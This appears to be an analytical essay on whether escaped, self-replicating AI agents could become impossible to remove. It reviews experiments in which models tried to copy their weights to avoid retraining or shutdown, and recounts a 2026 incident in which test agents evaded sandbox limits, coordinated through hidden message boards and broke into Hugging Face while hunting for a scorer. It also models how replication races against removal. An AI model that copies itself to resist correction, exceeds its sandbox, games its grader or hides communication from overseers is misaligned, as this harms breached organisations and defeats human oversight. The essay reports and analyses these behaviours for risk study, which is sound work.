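Air and colleagues summarise several of these studies. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server when told they would be replaced. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to send out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that more than half of the models they tested tried to copy themselves when they were under operational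 pressure and had access to a group of servers.

The control condition suggests that the threat of retraining caused the behaviour, and that Claude 3 Opus would rarely have done the same otherwise. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations. The models in these experiments also had an unusually easy opportunity, and trying to send out weights is at most trying to copy a file. None of the results shows that the model could have started a copy elsewhere or kept it running.

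Fudan's finding that 11 of 32 models copied themselves is harder to interpret. Wired reports that the prompts included "prevent yourself from being killed". A model that copies itself after reading this may be trying to survive, or may only be following the instruction. The difference matters for predicting what models will do without such an instruction, but it matters less if people release agents deliberately, because they can write the instruction into the prompt.

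### Survival against defenders

None of these experiments appears to have measured how many running copies survived weeks against active defenders. The table shows what each experiment counted as success.

| Study | Trials | Counted as success | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 | 10 per model | A working copy on an accessible machine | Starting a working copy |
| Black and colleagues | 86 tasks | Passing individual tasks | Parts of copying and persisting |
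| Greenblatt and colleagues | Not comparable | An attempt to send out weights | Trying to copy a file |
| Air and colleagues | 36 each for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | A copy that answers requests | Starting a working copy |
| Guan and colleagues | 15 runs of a week | Copies on further machines | Starting working copies |
| Zhou and Freeman, television boxes | One group of 15 boxes | Any output | Running a model |
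| Zhou and Freeman, simulated devices | 5 | A smaller model on all eight devices | Starting copies of another model |

The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how fast agents replicate but almost none about how fast people could remove them, and survival depends on both rates. A useful test would let agents spread on a large network while a professional security team tried to remove them, and would record both rates as each side adapted. It would have to last for weeks and include trials that start from many copies as well as trials that start from one, since a single copy may die out by chance.

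In November 2026, the security company Malbear Labs described a real attack in which an agent spent more than two weeks targeting a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that the provider hosted. The attack shows that agents can at least stay active for that long, but this agent had a human operator who could end the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* reports that the operator checked on its progress and sent short messages such as "Go on" and "Stop".

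The best available evidence about removal comes from ordinary malware. Mirai, a botnet of cameras, routers and similar devices, cut many American users off from much of the internet in 2016. Internet providers responded by notifying infected customers and limiting their connections to a short list of safe websites. iXBT reports that this isolation cleaned up 92% of Mirai infections in 14 days. That is about 17% of the remaining infections each day, far faster than Conficker's decline. The method reaches only customers whose provider takes part, so the rate for a worldwide botnet would be lower.

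Removal at that pace would quickly break up a model divided among 15 television boxes. If each box had a 17% chance of being cleaned on any given day, all 15 would still be infected a day later only about 6% of the time. Gemma4-26B-A4B would need at least three days to set itself up on a new device, so it would almost always lose at least one part first. An agent could guard against this by keeping spare copies of each part on other boxes, but it would then need more boxes and more traffic between them to do the same work.

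But cleaning a device does not always make it safe. Security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that owners cannot repair many cheap devices and have to replace them. If an owner restarts an infected television box and keeps using it, the same agent could return through the same flaw. A removal rate that counts such boxes as cleaned is too optimistic, because agents that can find them again would permanently lose far fewer devices than the 92% suggests.

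## Cases with only one of the two, and cases that combine them

Weights can leak without anyone running them, and agents can run out of control while their weights stay on their developer's machines. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented example of uncontrolled activity without a known leak.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers), and OpenAI meant them to have no internet access and no contact with one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had solved, and some of those may have no solution.

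The sandboxes shared one service that agents could install software from. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages there, and other agents found them. OpenAI later let researchers from Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had only six days and relied on AI agents, which made mistakes, to read most of the material.

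The agents got into Hugging Face's systems only because they hoped to find clues about a scorer in its private data. They had worked out the correct flags within hours, but a paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had found the flags. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the flags alone would have been enough. The agents got in using login details that users had exposed online and previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took private data and credentials.

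The attack weakened on 12 July, when many runs ended at once, including those of every central coordinator that METR had identified. METR does not know why. The next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It did this without knowing which model was behind the attack. A victim can end the activity on its own computers without finding the weights, but it can't do so anywhere else.

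For six more days, agents attacked OpenAI's own research network, where they gained administrator control over a cluster of machines. Some of the activity on 19 July came from a different model in a separate test. That model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain access. The operation outlasted many of the agents involved because new agents could use the notes and credentials of earlier ones.

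On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the runs. In the first hours of 20 July its staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down the main research model's whole family and locked away the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) from the same family. Although OpenAI owned the machines and had the right to switch them off, it took ten days to find the last version in use.

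In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. This ended the activity, but OpenAI still has the weights.

Dean Ball writes that the agents did not copy their weights, and none of the 16 events in OpenAI's published timeline is a transfer of weights. This doesn't prove that no copy was made, because the timeline can only include what investigators noticed. Some commentators have asked OpenAI to demonstrate that no copy is running elsewhere. A leak seems unlikely, since companies usually keep weights on better-guarded machines than the ones that carry out an agent's commands. But the request is reasonable, because if a copy had got out, stopping every run at OpenAI would not have stopped it.

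Other consequences were harder to undo than the activity itself. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations possibly affected by its models, in this incident or others. Some agents had used public wiki pages as message boards, and people had to clean up those pages. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models broke into real systems during tests. They blame test environments that had been wrongly connected to the internet.

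### Rogue agents and sovereign agents

Ball calls the July agents rogue, because no human had approved the attack, but not sovereign. He uses "sovereign" for an agent that pays for its own compute and cannot be shut down from any single place.

The technology news site ITWeb reaches the same conclusion on financial grounds. The agents earned nothing, held no funds and bought no compute. They did take some compute, using a customer's sandbox at the cloud company Modal as a base and running code on Hugging Face's servers. But those machines only carried out commands while the models kept running on OpenAI's accelerators, so this is consistent with Ball's statement that the agents didn't try to obtain replacement compute. Once OpenAI stopped the runs, a program that the agents had left on somebody else's server would have received no more instructions.

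If a rogue agent has a sponsor, the sponsor will usually want to stop it and be able to, so the main question is how soon anyone notices. Eleven days passed between the first message on the July board and the alert that led OpenAI to end the runs. Earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious network activity from an ExploitGym test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. ITWeb reports OpenAI's estimate that software for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, if it had been on. Noticing a sovereign agent would not be enough, because someone would still have to find a way to stop it.

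The definition that Qu and colleagues give does not require a sovereign agent to possess its own weights. If an agent bought inference from whichever of five companies would sell it, no single company could shut it down, even though no weights had leaked.

### An agent on a borrowed model

An agent that relies on other people's models needs to copy only its harness and memory. If these total five megabytes, sending them over a 100-megabit connection would take less than half a second, while sending the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 would take more than eight hours. The agent could also leave spare copies of its notes in dozens of email accounts, or on a website that nobody looks after.

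This agent could fit the second meaning of "cannot be recalled" but not the first. People might be unable to stop it even though every copy of its weights is where it should be.

The agent is vulnerable because the companies selling it inference can read everything it sends them, including its instructions and plans. A company that has identified one copy can search for others with similar instructions. Few companies sell models that can work alone for long periods, so if they shared what they found, they could close all of the agent's accounts in a single day.

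The agent might respond by rewording its instructions, buying stolen accounts or moving to an open-weight model. Dozens of companies can host an open-weight model, and anyone who runs one on their own hardware can keep the requests private. The advantage of having only a few sellers will last only until open-weight models are good enough for the work. That may happen within months if they stay as close behind the best closed models as Epoch AI estimates.

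Whether an agent with a new model is still the same agent hardly matters for removal, because a company that keeps receiving the same fraudulent invoices from the same accounts still has the same problem. In a small example from the July incident, a second model used what the first had left behind. Switching models may still slow the agent down if the new model is too weak to carry out the old one's plans.

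Copies might also change their own instructions as they spread. Removal would then favour the versions that sellers find hardest to recognise, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But most random changes to working instructions probably make them worse, and plenty of species have died out despite mutating.

### A model that people want to keep running

In *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, the blogger Goedecke describes how a model could spread with people's help. The model obtains its own weights and publishes them under the name of an invented company. If it is any good, inference providers rush to offer it and users connect it to their tools, so it soon runs on many machines without breaking into any of them.

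The disguise solves the hardware problem. Goedecke supposes that a leading model might need 20 or 30 of the latest accelerators, and that somebody would notice if it took over equipment worth millions of dollars. But people who want to use the model would happily provide the equipment.

Goedecke thinks getting the weights would be the hardest step. After that, the release would look much like a real one, since DeepSeek was also fairly unknown before it published its first open-weight model. Hugging Face's response to the July attack shows how useful open-weight models can be. It tried to analyse the attackers' commands with commercial models first, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. So it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and it now advises other organisations to have a similar model ready before they need one.

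A popular open-weight model clearly satisfies the first meaning, because nobody can delete all the files. It satisfies the second only in a loose sense. Goedecke writes that the model "cannot easily be turned off", which is true only of all the runs together, since each run has a sponsor who can end it in seconds. The model keeps running because at any time somebody somewhere wants to use it. When a better model is released, users will switch, and hosting companies will want to use their accelerators for something else.

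It's also debatable whether such a model has escaped. The copies wouldn't remember the release or need to share a plan. Goedecke still calls it an escape because the copies would tend to think alike and might pursue interests of their own while working on users' tasks. A copy correcting a spreadsheet for an accountant has no obvious way to coordinate with the others. But the July agents also started separately, each with its own task, and they found one another because they shared a service. Copies of a popular model might find one another on a public website. If some of them earned money secretly and rented servers, they could start to become self-maintaining.

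### An agent that somebody releases on purpose

People have told Ball that they plan to release sovereign agents. Some see it as performance art, and others are convinced that computation can never be unsafe because it is only mathematics. They could use an open-weight model, so they wouldn't have to steal one.

Someone could put a small open-weight model in a harness, give it a wallet containing $5,000 and tell it to stay alive. As long as that person keeps the passwords, the police can order them to shut the agent down. If the person destroys the passwords, the agent has no sponsor. At $168 a week, the price of the cheapest setup in Palisade Research's study, the money would last nearly 30 weeks even if the agent earned nothing.

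The person could also use the money to run 20 copies at once for about ten days. This would avoid the single-copy stage, when a lineage is easiest to stop and may die out by chance. The copies would still have to find enough income or free compute within those ten days to keep replicating faster than defenders removed them, and there is little evidence that they could.

ITWeb is more confident that agents could support themselves. It argues that anyone can already buy what an agent needs to earn and hold money, rent compute and replicate, so only "four procurement decisions" separate a misbehaving test agent from one that no single party can switch off. This understates the difficulty, because an agent that rents a server also has to earn enough to keep paying for it.

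ITWeb's legal argument is stronger. Laws such as the EU's AI Act depend on identifying a responsible party, and an agent that funds itself and replicates has no operator for a regulator to punish. The person who released it may still be guilty of fraud or computer crime. Prosecuting them might discourage others, but it would not stop the agent if they had really given up control.

Copies can be impossible to recall in both senses when someone deliberately releases an agent that runs on a published model. The weights can't be recalled because they are already public, and the agent's activity may also be impossible to stop if the agent is good at surviving. Public weights don't guarantee that the activity will continue, because most agents released this way may run out of money.

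### A stored copy that another agent restarts

A stored copy can't start itself, but an agent can arrange for something else to start it. Before defenders shut the agent down, it might set a timer on a rented server or tell other agents where to find the files. The stored copy is then part of a system that can recover from the loss of every running copy.

OpenAI had a mild version of this problem before the Hugging Face attack. In May, its agents set up a message board in the shared service. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline and wiped the board while rebuilding it. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents built a new board by a different method. OpenAI notes that the agents' model had been in training while the old board existed. The messages were gone, but the model had learned the habit of using such channels, and that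 habit was stored in its weights. OpenAI had restarted the problem itself by resuming the tests, because the people handling the crash did not realise how important the board was.

The table compares the cases.

| Case | Weights outside the developer's control | Running without a sponsor | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 agents | No sign of it | No | OpenAI |
| Agent on a borrowed model | No | Yes, if it can pay and change sellers | The sellers of inference, acting together |
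| Popular open-weight model | Yes | No | Each user or host, but only for their own copy |
| Deliberately released agent | Yes, if it uses a published model | Yes, once its maker gives up control | Hosts and payment firms, if they act faster than it replicates |
| Stored copy that an agent restarts | Yes | Only after a restart | Whoever can remove both the running copies and the cause of the restarts |

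### How restarts change removal

In one of the earlier examples, each copy made 0.10 new copies a day and defenders removed 12% of copies a day. Removals exceeded replications by 0.02 per copy per day, so the lineage was certain to die out.

Now add a cause of restarts that defenders can't reach, such as an unknown person with a drive, which starts one new copy a month on average. If *m* copies are running on average, the lineage loses 0.02 × *m* copies a day on balance and gains 1/30 of a copy a day from restarts. In the long run the two are equal:

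0.02 × *m* = 1/30

This gives an average of about 1.7 running copies, where the model without restarts gives zero.

The lineage would often look extinct. In this model, no copies are running about 55% of the time, since (1 − 0.10/0.12)^((1/30)/0.10) ≈ 0.55. Quiet periods last 30 days on average and outbreaks about 25 days. During an outbreak, about 3.7 copies are running on average. Ten or more are running about 3% of the time, counting both outbreaks and quiet periods.

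Defenders can improve these figures by removing copies faster or by making restarts rarer. The table assumes that each copy still makes 0.10 new copies a day.

| Restarts | Share of copies removed per day | Average number running | Time with none running |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a week | 12% | 7.1 | 8% |
| One a month | 12% | 1.7 | 55% |
| One a month | 20% | 0.33 | 79% |
| One a year | 12% | 0.14 | 95% |

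Making restarts rarer doesn't require finding every copy of the weights. For example, the police might arrest the person who keeps restarting the agent, or a cloud company might delete a server with a suspicious timer on it. If the running copies do the restarting, it is another form of replication and stops when the last copy stops. The long-run average therefore stays above zero only if the cause of the restarts survives the removal of the running copies.

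With monthly restarts and 12% removal, each restart leads to an average of six copies, including the restarted one, before its line dies out. Defenders would have to shut down about 73 copies a year for as long as the restarts continued. This outcome falls between success and defeat, because the work never ends but the number of copies stays small and the defenders' workload doesn't grow.

The balance depends on defenders keeping up the effort. If they became complacent and removal fell to 8% a day, each restart would have a 20% chance of founding a lineage that grew without limit. At one restart a month, the first such lineage would start after about five months on average.

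It takes a long time to know whether a quiet period is permanent. If restarts still happen once a month on average, there is only a 5% chance of going 90 days without one, so three quiet months are fairly good evidence that they have stopped. If they happen once a year, defenders would have to wait three years for equally good evidence, and a stored drive could easily last that long.

Real restarts would be less regular. An old copy may have an empty wallet and passwords that no longer work, and people may have fixed every flaw it knows how to exploit, so it would probably spread more slowly than it did the first time. But the person restarting it could give it money and a better harness, and cheaper hardware would let it run in more places. Several people might also restart copies at the same time after reading about the model in the news.

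Repeated deliberate releases have the same effect in the model. If someone releases a new agent every month and each one spreads like a restarted copy, the average number running is again 1.7, even if every earlier copy has disappeared.

### Smallpox

Smallpox is a real example of people stopping something from spreading while stored copies remained. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Laboratories had kept samples of the virus, and two of them, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold official stocks.

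The disease could return from these stocks. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in a building where a laboratory was studying the virus. She died, and her mother also caught it but survived. Health officials traced and isolated their contacts, and the outbreak, which counts as one restart in the model, ended with those two cases.

Smallpox is also an example of how continuing effort can go well. The two laboratories guard their stocks, and governments keep vaccine in reserve, which costs little compared with fighting the disease. But routine vaccination ended decades ago, so a new outbreak would spread among people with much less immunity than in 1978. Defenders of computer systems could become vulnerable in a similar way if they stopped watching for an agent that hadn't appeared for years.

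The comparison with smallpox understates how many copies of a leaked model could exist. Governments know where the official smallpox samples are and can inspect them, but in 2014 staff clearing out a storage room in Maryland found forgotten vials from the 1950s, some of which still contained live virus. Nobody could make a reliable list of a leaked model's copies. Anyone with a copy can make another perfect one in a few hours and store it in a drawer, without needing a guarded freezer.

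In another respect the comparison is too pessimistic. Smallpox spreads from person to person on its own, whereas a restarted agent has to rent or steal suitable hardware for every new copy. A single release of the virus would therefore be much harder to contain than a single restart of today's agents. However, a smallpox vaccine protects people for years, while fixing one software flaw doesn't stop an agent from looking for another.

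The virus's genetic sequence resembles a weight file more closely than the frozen samples do. Scientists published the sequence in the 1990s, and nobody could now delete every copy. But it can't infect anyone unless a skilled laboratory first turns it into a virus.

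## Which meaning the point-of-no-return argument needs

The argument that escaped AI copies create a point of no return is usually only a sentence or two long, so its assumptions are easy to miss. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Escape: after some event, copies of an AI system exist outside their developer's control.
2. Permanence: nobody can ever remove all of these copies.
3. Continuing harm: the copies that remain go on causing serious harm, or make it worse, without any further human decision.
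4. No defence: nothing people do later can keep this harm within bounds.

The conclusion is that people must prevent the event, because they can't deal with it afterwards.

The conclusion of the point-of-no-return argument doesn't follow if any premise is missing. Permanent copies that did no harm wouldn't be worth preventing. Copies that did limited harm would be like spam, which nobody has managed to stop but filters mostly hide.

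Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), similarly argue that existential risks call for prevention because nobody can learn from such a failure. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, and catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Their argument depends on the harm being beyond repair. People can learn a great deal from a leak even if they never get the files back, so permanent copies alone don't justify the same conclusion.

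### The premises applied to stored files

The LLaMA leak makes it easy to show that stored files can escape, and nearly as easy to show that the escape is permanent. The argument fails to establish continuing harm, because a stored file does nothing until a person or a running program loads it. Any harm would then also result from that person's further decision or from the program itself.

With thousands of copies in circulation, someone may well run one. But this is a prediction about people, and it needs evidence about who they are and what they want.

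### The premises applied to running agents

An agent can escape its developer's control with or without its weights, since it can buy inference from a company as an ordinary customer. It is much harder to establish that the escape is permanent.

One of the fuller statements of the argument is *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 forum post from CeSIA. According to the post, once somebody leaks or publishes a model that can pay its own running costs, copy itself and adapt to avoid shutdown, it will probably be too late to stop it. Restarting every server at the big cloud companies wouldn't be enough, because people could download the model and launch it again, or an agent could lie dormant on a private computer. Switching off the internet to stop it would eventually starve cities.

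In the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, the author accepts that human defences would slow self-maintaining agents down a lot. More defence might make their numbers fall. Whether they are permanent therefore depends on how fast they replicate, how fast people remove them and how much effort people are willing to make.

People might also leave agents running because removing them would be worse than tolerating them. This doesn't yet mean that people can't stop them, and the harm is roughly bounded, since people would have reason to remove the agents once it grew large enough. To reach a point of no return from there, the harm would have to arrive too suddenly for anyone to react, removal would have to become harder faster than the harm grew, or the victims would have to be people without the power to act. All of these are possible, and how much expense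 and disruption drastic removal would involve is an open question.

Continuing harm is the premise that self-maintaining agents can satisfy and leaked weights can't. An agent that pays for its servers by defrauding pensioners will keep doing so without further instructions. Being hard to remove doesn't by itself make an agent harmful, though. An agent that translated product manuals at a fair price could be just as hard to remove, and the main people to suffer would be human translators who lost work.

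The last premise, that no defence would work, is the least certain. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that monitors agents, said a universal off switch is nearly impossible today and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. But he also said existing cyber defences still work, although attacks will come faster. So he thinks people can defend themselves against agents they can't switch off.

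*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a reason why this is possible. People have control at different levels, and losing it at a less crucial level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a more crucial one. A hospital might be unable to stop agents from sending it fake invoices but still control its payments, patient records and operating theatres. RAND, an American research organisation, expects misbehaving AI to become a permanent risk for businesses and governments, with incidents ranging from minor mistakes to physical damage. Businesses already manage permanent risks such as fire and fraud, so even if RAND is right, the harm could still be kept within bounds.

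None of this shows that defences would work against a capable agent trying to survive. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that researchers don't yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. In one test of Anthropic's monitoring, 20 of 40 specially designed simulated attacks went unnoticed in all ten trials. Nobody can watch the whole internet as closely as an AI company can watch its own computers.

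### How the argument slips from files to agents

The point-of-no-return argument is that nobody can remove all the copies and the copies keep doing harm, so the harm will never end. It seems strongest when "copies" means files in the first premise and agents in the second, but that is an equivocation, because the word changes meaning partway through the argument.

The same mistake is obvious with a poison recipe. Nobody can delete every copy of the recipe, and the poison kills people who drink it. It doesn't follow that people will always be dying of this poison, because somebody has to make it and give it to them.

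*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* comes close to this mistake when it lists a "torrented and undeletable" model and an "unkillable" agent among the reasons recovery would be impossible. But it also suggests a connection between the two, since people could download the model and launch the agent again. That argument has merit, but it depends on people choosing to do so.

A careful definition can prevent confusion between the two meanings. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), a mathematical study of how populations of AI agents might grow, counts only active systems as members of a population, so a million stored copies of a model count as zero. Copying the weights, renting a server or restarting a system increases the population only if it produces another active system that can help add more.

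The argument can avoid the equivocation by being about files and the people who use them, about agents alone, or about agents that people keep restarting from files.

### A misuse version

The misuse version replaces continuing harm with a different premise, that enough people will choose to use the file harmfully. It needs no self-maintaining agents. Its central quantity is the number of extra disasters that the file causes:

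extra disasters per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it)

In the earlier example, a leaked model raised a terrorist group's chance of making a weapon from 1% to 5%. If one such group tries each year, the leak adds an expected 0.04 disasters a year, or 0.4 over ten years. If the developer could recall every copy after one year, the total would be 0.04. Nine-tenths of the expected harm over the ten years therefore comes from being unable to recall the copies after the first year, even though the file does nothing by itself.

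If somebody else publishes an equally capable model after four months, the total is only about 0.013, however long the leaked file lasts.

Defending this version requires evidence on how much the model helps, how many people would try and how quickly others could put defences in place. The evidence on the first point is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out meaningful help for novices trying to develop biological weapons. That is weaker than evidence that the models do provide such help. But the safeguards protect the public only while the developer controls the model, so a leak would expose the public to whatever risk the tests couldn't rule out.

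*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a test that OpenAI ran before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. Judging by these scores, a thief who took the closed model would have gained little in this area over people who used free ones. The scores don't show how much any of these models would help in a real laboratory.

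The number of attempts may be the hardest thing to measure. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks, so at least some people want them. But Tse and colleagues point out that developers can't observe how people use published weights or trace a particular misuse back to its source. Users can also remove watermarks, the hidden signals that identify text or images as AI-generated. A lack of known attempts is therefore hardly any evidence that a published model is safe, though a lack of known disasters is some evidence.

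The misuse version needs less speculation about future technology than the others, because people already misuse software. But it supports a point of no return only for a few capabilities. If the worst use of a model is writing phishing emails, banks and email providers can respond after the leak, much as they do to other fraud.

### A loss-of-control version

The loss-of-control version of the argument is about agents at every step. They have to survive and also become more powerful, because people may always be able to contain a population that stays small and weak. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, includes both parts in its definition of a power-seeking agent, which escapes its developer's control and then accumulates computing power, money, labour or other resources in ways that lead to significant harm.

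In the paper's scenario, an agent inside a leading AI company recognises that an upcoming evaluation may lead to it being modified or shut down. By the time researchers notice its unusual use of resources and try to isolate it, several copies are already running elsewhere. The copies make the agent harder to stop, but they would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe if all they could do was pay their own running costs.

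Crawley and Tanaka's model is useful here because it shows how a population could take off without any improvement in the individual agents. In the model, all the agents in a population of size *N* work together on one attempt to gain access to more computers. The population changes according to

τ × d*N*/d*t* = *N* × [κ × *p*(*N*) − μ]

Here τ is the length of an attempt, *p*(*N*) is the chance that it succeeds, κ is the average number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost during the attempt. The population grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if it is smaller.

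Suppose that an attempt takes a week, that a success adds one agent for every two already running, and that people shut down 30% of the agents each week. Attempts must then succeed more than 60% of the time for the population to grow. If ten agents working together succeed 40% of the time, they gain two agents a week on average and lose three. If 100 agents succeed 70% of the time, they gain 35 and lose 30. The larger group grows and the smaller one dies out, even though every agent is the same. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

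Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in groups than alone. If agents worked independently, their number would not have this effect, because each agent's chance of success would not depend on the others.

The Allee effect makes large starting populations more dangerous, and AI companies already run some. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. A safety test on ten agents could miss what 10,000 would do together. But the threshold also helps defenders, who wouldn't have to find every agent. If they reduced the group of 100 to ten, the rest would tend to die out at the same rate of removal.

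Crawley and Tanaka present this as a toy model and don't claim to predict real populations. In the model, people remove the same share of agents however many there are. A larger population might attract more attention and lose a larger share, which they mention as a possible extension. That could slow or stop the growth.

More agents also don't necessarily have more power. The two million television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's example would produce only about as much output as 40 good accelerators. Power is partly relative. Suppose that the agents' computing power grows by 50% a year while everyone else's doubles. After four years, the agents would have about five times as much computing power as they started with, but their share of the total would have fallen by about two-thirds. They could still become more dangerous if the harm depended on an absolute ability, such as making a virus.

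*We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* argues that natural selection would make the agents more powerful over time. The copies best at surviving would leave the most descendants, and the agents' goals might shift towards self-preservation. The author's personal estimate, which isn't based on a calculation, is a 60% probability that agents able to hide and resist shutdown would start an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

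Selection might also work the other way and favor agents that attract little attention. An agent that steals millions of dollars gives the police a reason to look for it, while one that earns a modest living and bothers nobody may last for years. The post gives the example of an agent that plays dead to avoid elimination. If it played dead most of the time, it would be hard to remove but would do little harm. This route leads to a point of no return only if the copies that survive best also grow the most powerful.

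In a stronger form of the loss-of-control version, the point of no return could come while every copy of the weights is still on the developer's computers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which activating a superintelligence before solving alignment (the problem of giving an AI system safe goals) is itself irreversible. On this view, people could never regain control of the system or change its goals. This argument depends mostly on the assumption that the system is superintelligent, and evidence about today's agents can do little to confirm or refute that assumption.

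The more modest form of the argument needs the kind of test described earlier, in which agents face active defenders. It also needs evidence that agents gain resources faster than the people trying to contain them, or that they can acquire some dangerous ability without that advantage. Existing replication experiments don't measure any of this.

### A version that combines files and agents

In the combined version, the danger comes from running agents, and removing them is never final. Even if defenders shut down every agent, somebody with a stored file can start another one, as in the earlier examples of restarts.

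This version of the argument can succeed even if each outbreak is easy to stop. Suppose that people restart an agent 12 times a year and that each restart has a 1% chance of founding a population that nobody can contain. The chance that this happens is about 11% in the first year and about 70% over ten years, and it approaches certainty over longer periods if these rates stay the same.

But defences may improve. If they halve the chance from each restart every year, to 0.5% in the second year, 0.25% in the third and so on, the total chance that an uncontainable population ever appears is only about 21%, even if the files last forever and the restarts never stop. A permanent file therefore doesn't make disaster inevitable. The outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than the agents that people can build from the file.

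The Allee effect would make small restarts less dangerous, since one agent would be far below the threshold. Someone might instead start 1,000 agents at once. At the Palisade study's lowest cost of $168 a week per agent, this would cost $168,000 a week until the agents could support themselves. A government or a rich enthusiast could afford this, and a criminal might manage it with stolen compute, but most people with a copy of the file could not.

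There is some evidence that people would try. In November 2026 Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on sovereign agents. According to Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, he mentions Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, whose developers claimed to have created an AI that could fund itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. Hayum notes that agents had limited abilities at the time but have become much more capable since. Conway is good evidence that some people want such agents to exist, but much weaker evidence that the agents could survive.

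Defenders could also try to stop leaked files from being run as agents. Axios describes a 2024 CNAS proposal for AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. A leaked file would still be permanent, but much less useful to someone whose chips would not run it. CNAS acknowledged that existing versions of the technology would need protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass it, and that countries would have to coordinate to put it in all cutting-edge chips. Chips already sold without it would presumably keep working.

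To support the combined version, researchers would need to estimate how often people would restart agents, how likely each restart is to succeed, and whether that likelihood is rising or falling. No experiment seems to have measured these.

### Survival on scraps of compute

The top commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* doesn't find self-replicating agents a very compelling threat. The agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to avoid shutdown. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with far less computing power, and they would need to fool the police if they spent a lot of money. Meanwhile, people would be deliberately deploying millions of other models, some of them on very sensitive tasks. The commenter accepts that superintelligent agents could overcome these difficulties, but thinks agents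 of roughly human ability would be less worrying than models that subvert important institutions from within.

This is a good objection to the loss-of-control version, because it separates survival from growth in power. One reply is that slow replicators may come before faster ones. An agent that takes days to copy itself might become much quicker with a better model, which it could download. If open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, agents in the wild could stay fairly close to the frontier without doing any research.

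The reply is limited because better models tend to need more hardware, which these agents lack, and because defenders can download the same models. A fast replicator could also appear without any slow ones before it. Slow replicators would add a head start in money, hidden accounts and experience of avoiding removal, but they might equally give defenders practice. The post predicts that early versions will be "very dumb" and says people could probably stop them if they became disruptive enough.

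Qu and colleagues argue instead that rare agents could still matter a great deal, because early malware, botnets and blockchain systems also seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. These examples show that something marginal can become important, but they are all successes. A fair comparison would include the many computer viruses that stayed marginal and disappeared.

Even weak agents might also matter if governments tried to pause the training of more powerful models. Governments could check on known companies and data centres, but not on agents whose location they didn't know. If those agents could train or improve models, a pause would be harder to agree on and enforce. But the agents would need enough compute to do this, and governments that could enforce a worldwide pause could probably also restrict the agents' access to compute.

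### If self-maintaining agents are inevitable

Another objection is that a red line can't hold because somebody will eventually release a self-maintaining agent whatever the rules are. Qu and colleagues conclude that regulation and legal liability wouldn't prevent every release, since some developers would still release such agents for profit, as an experiment, or out of ideology.

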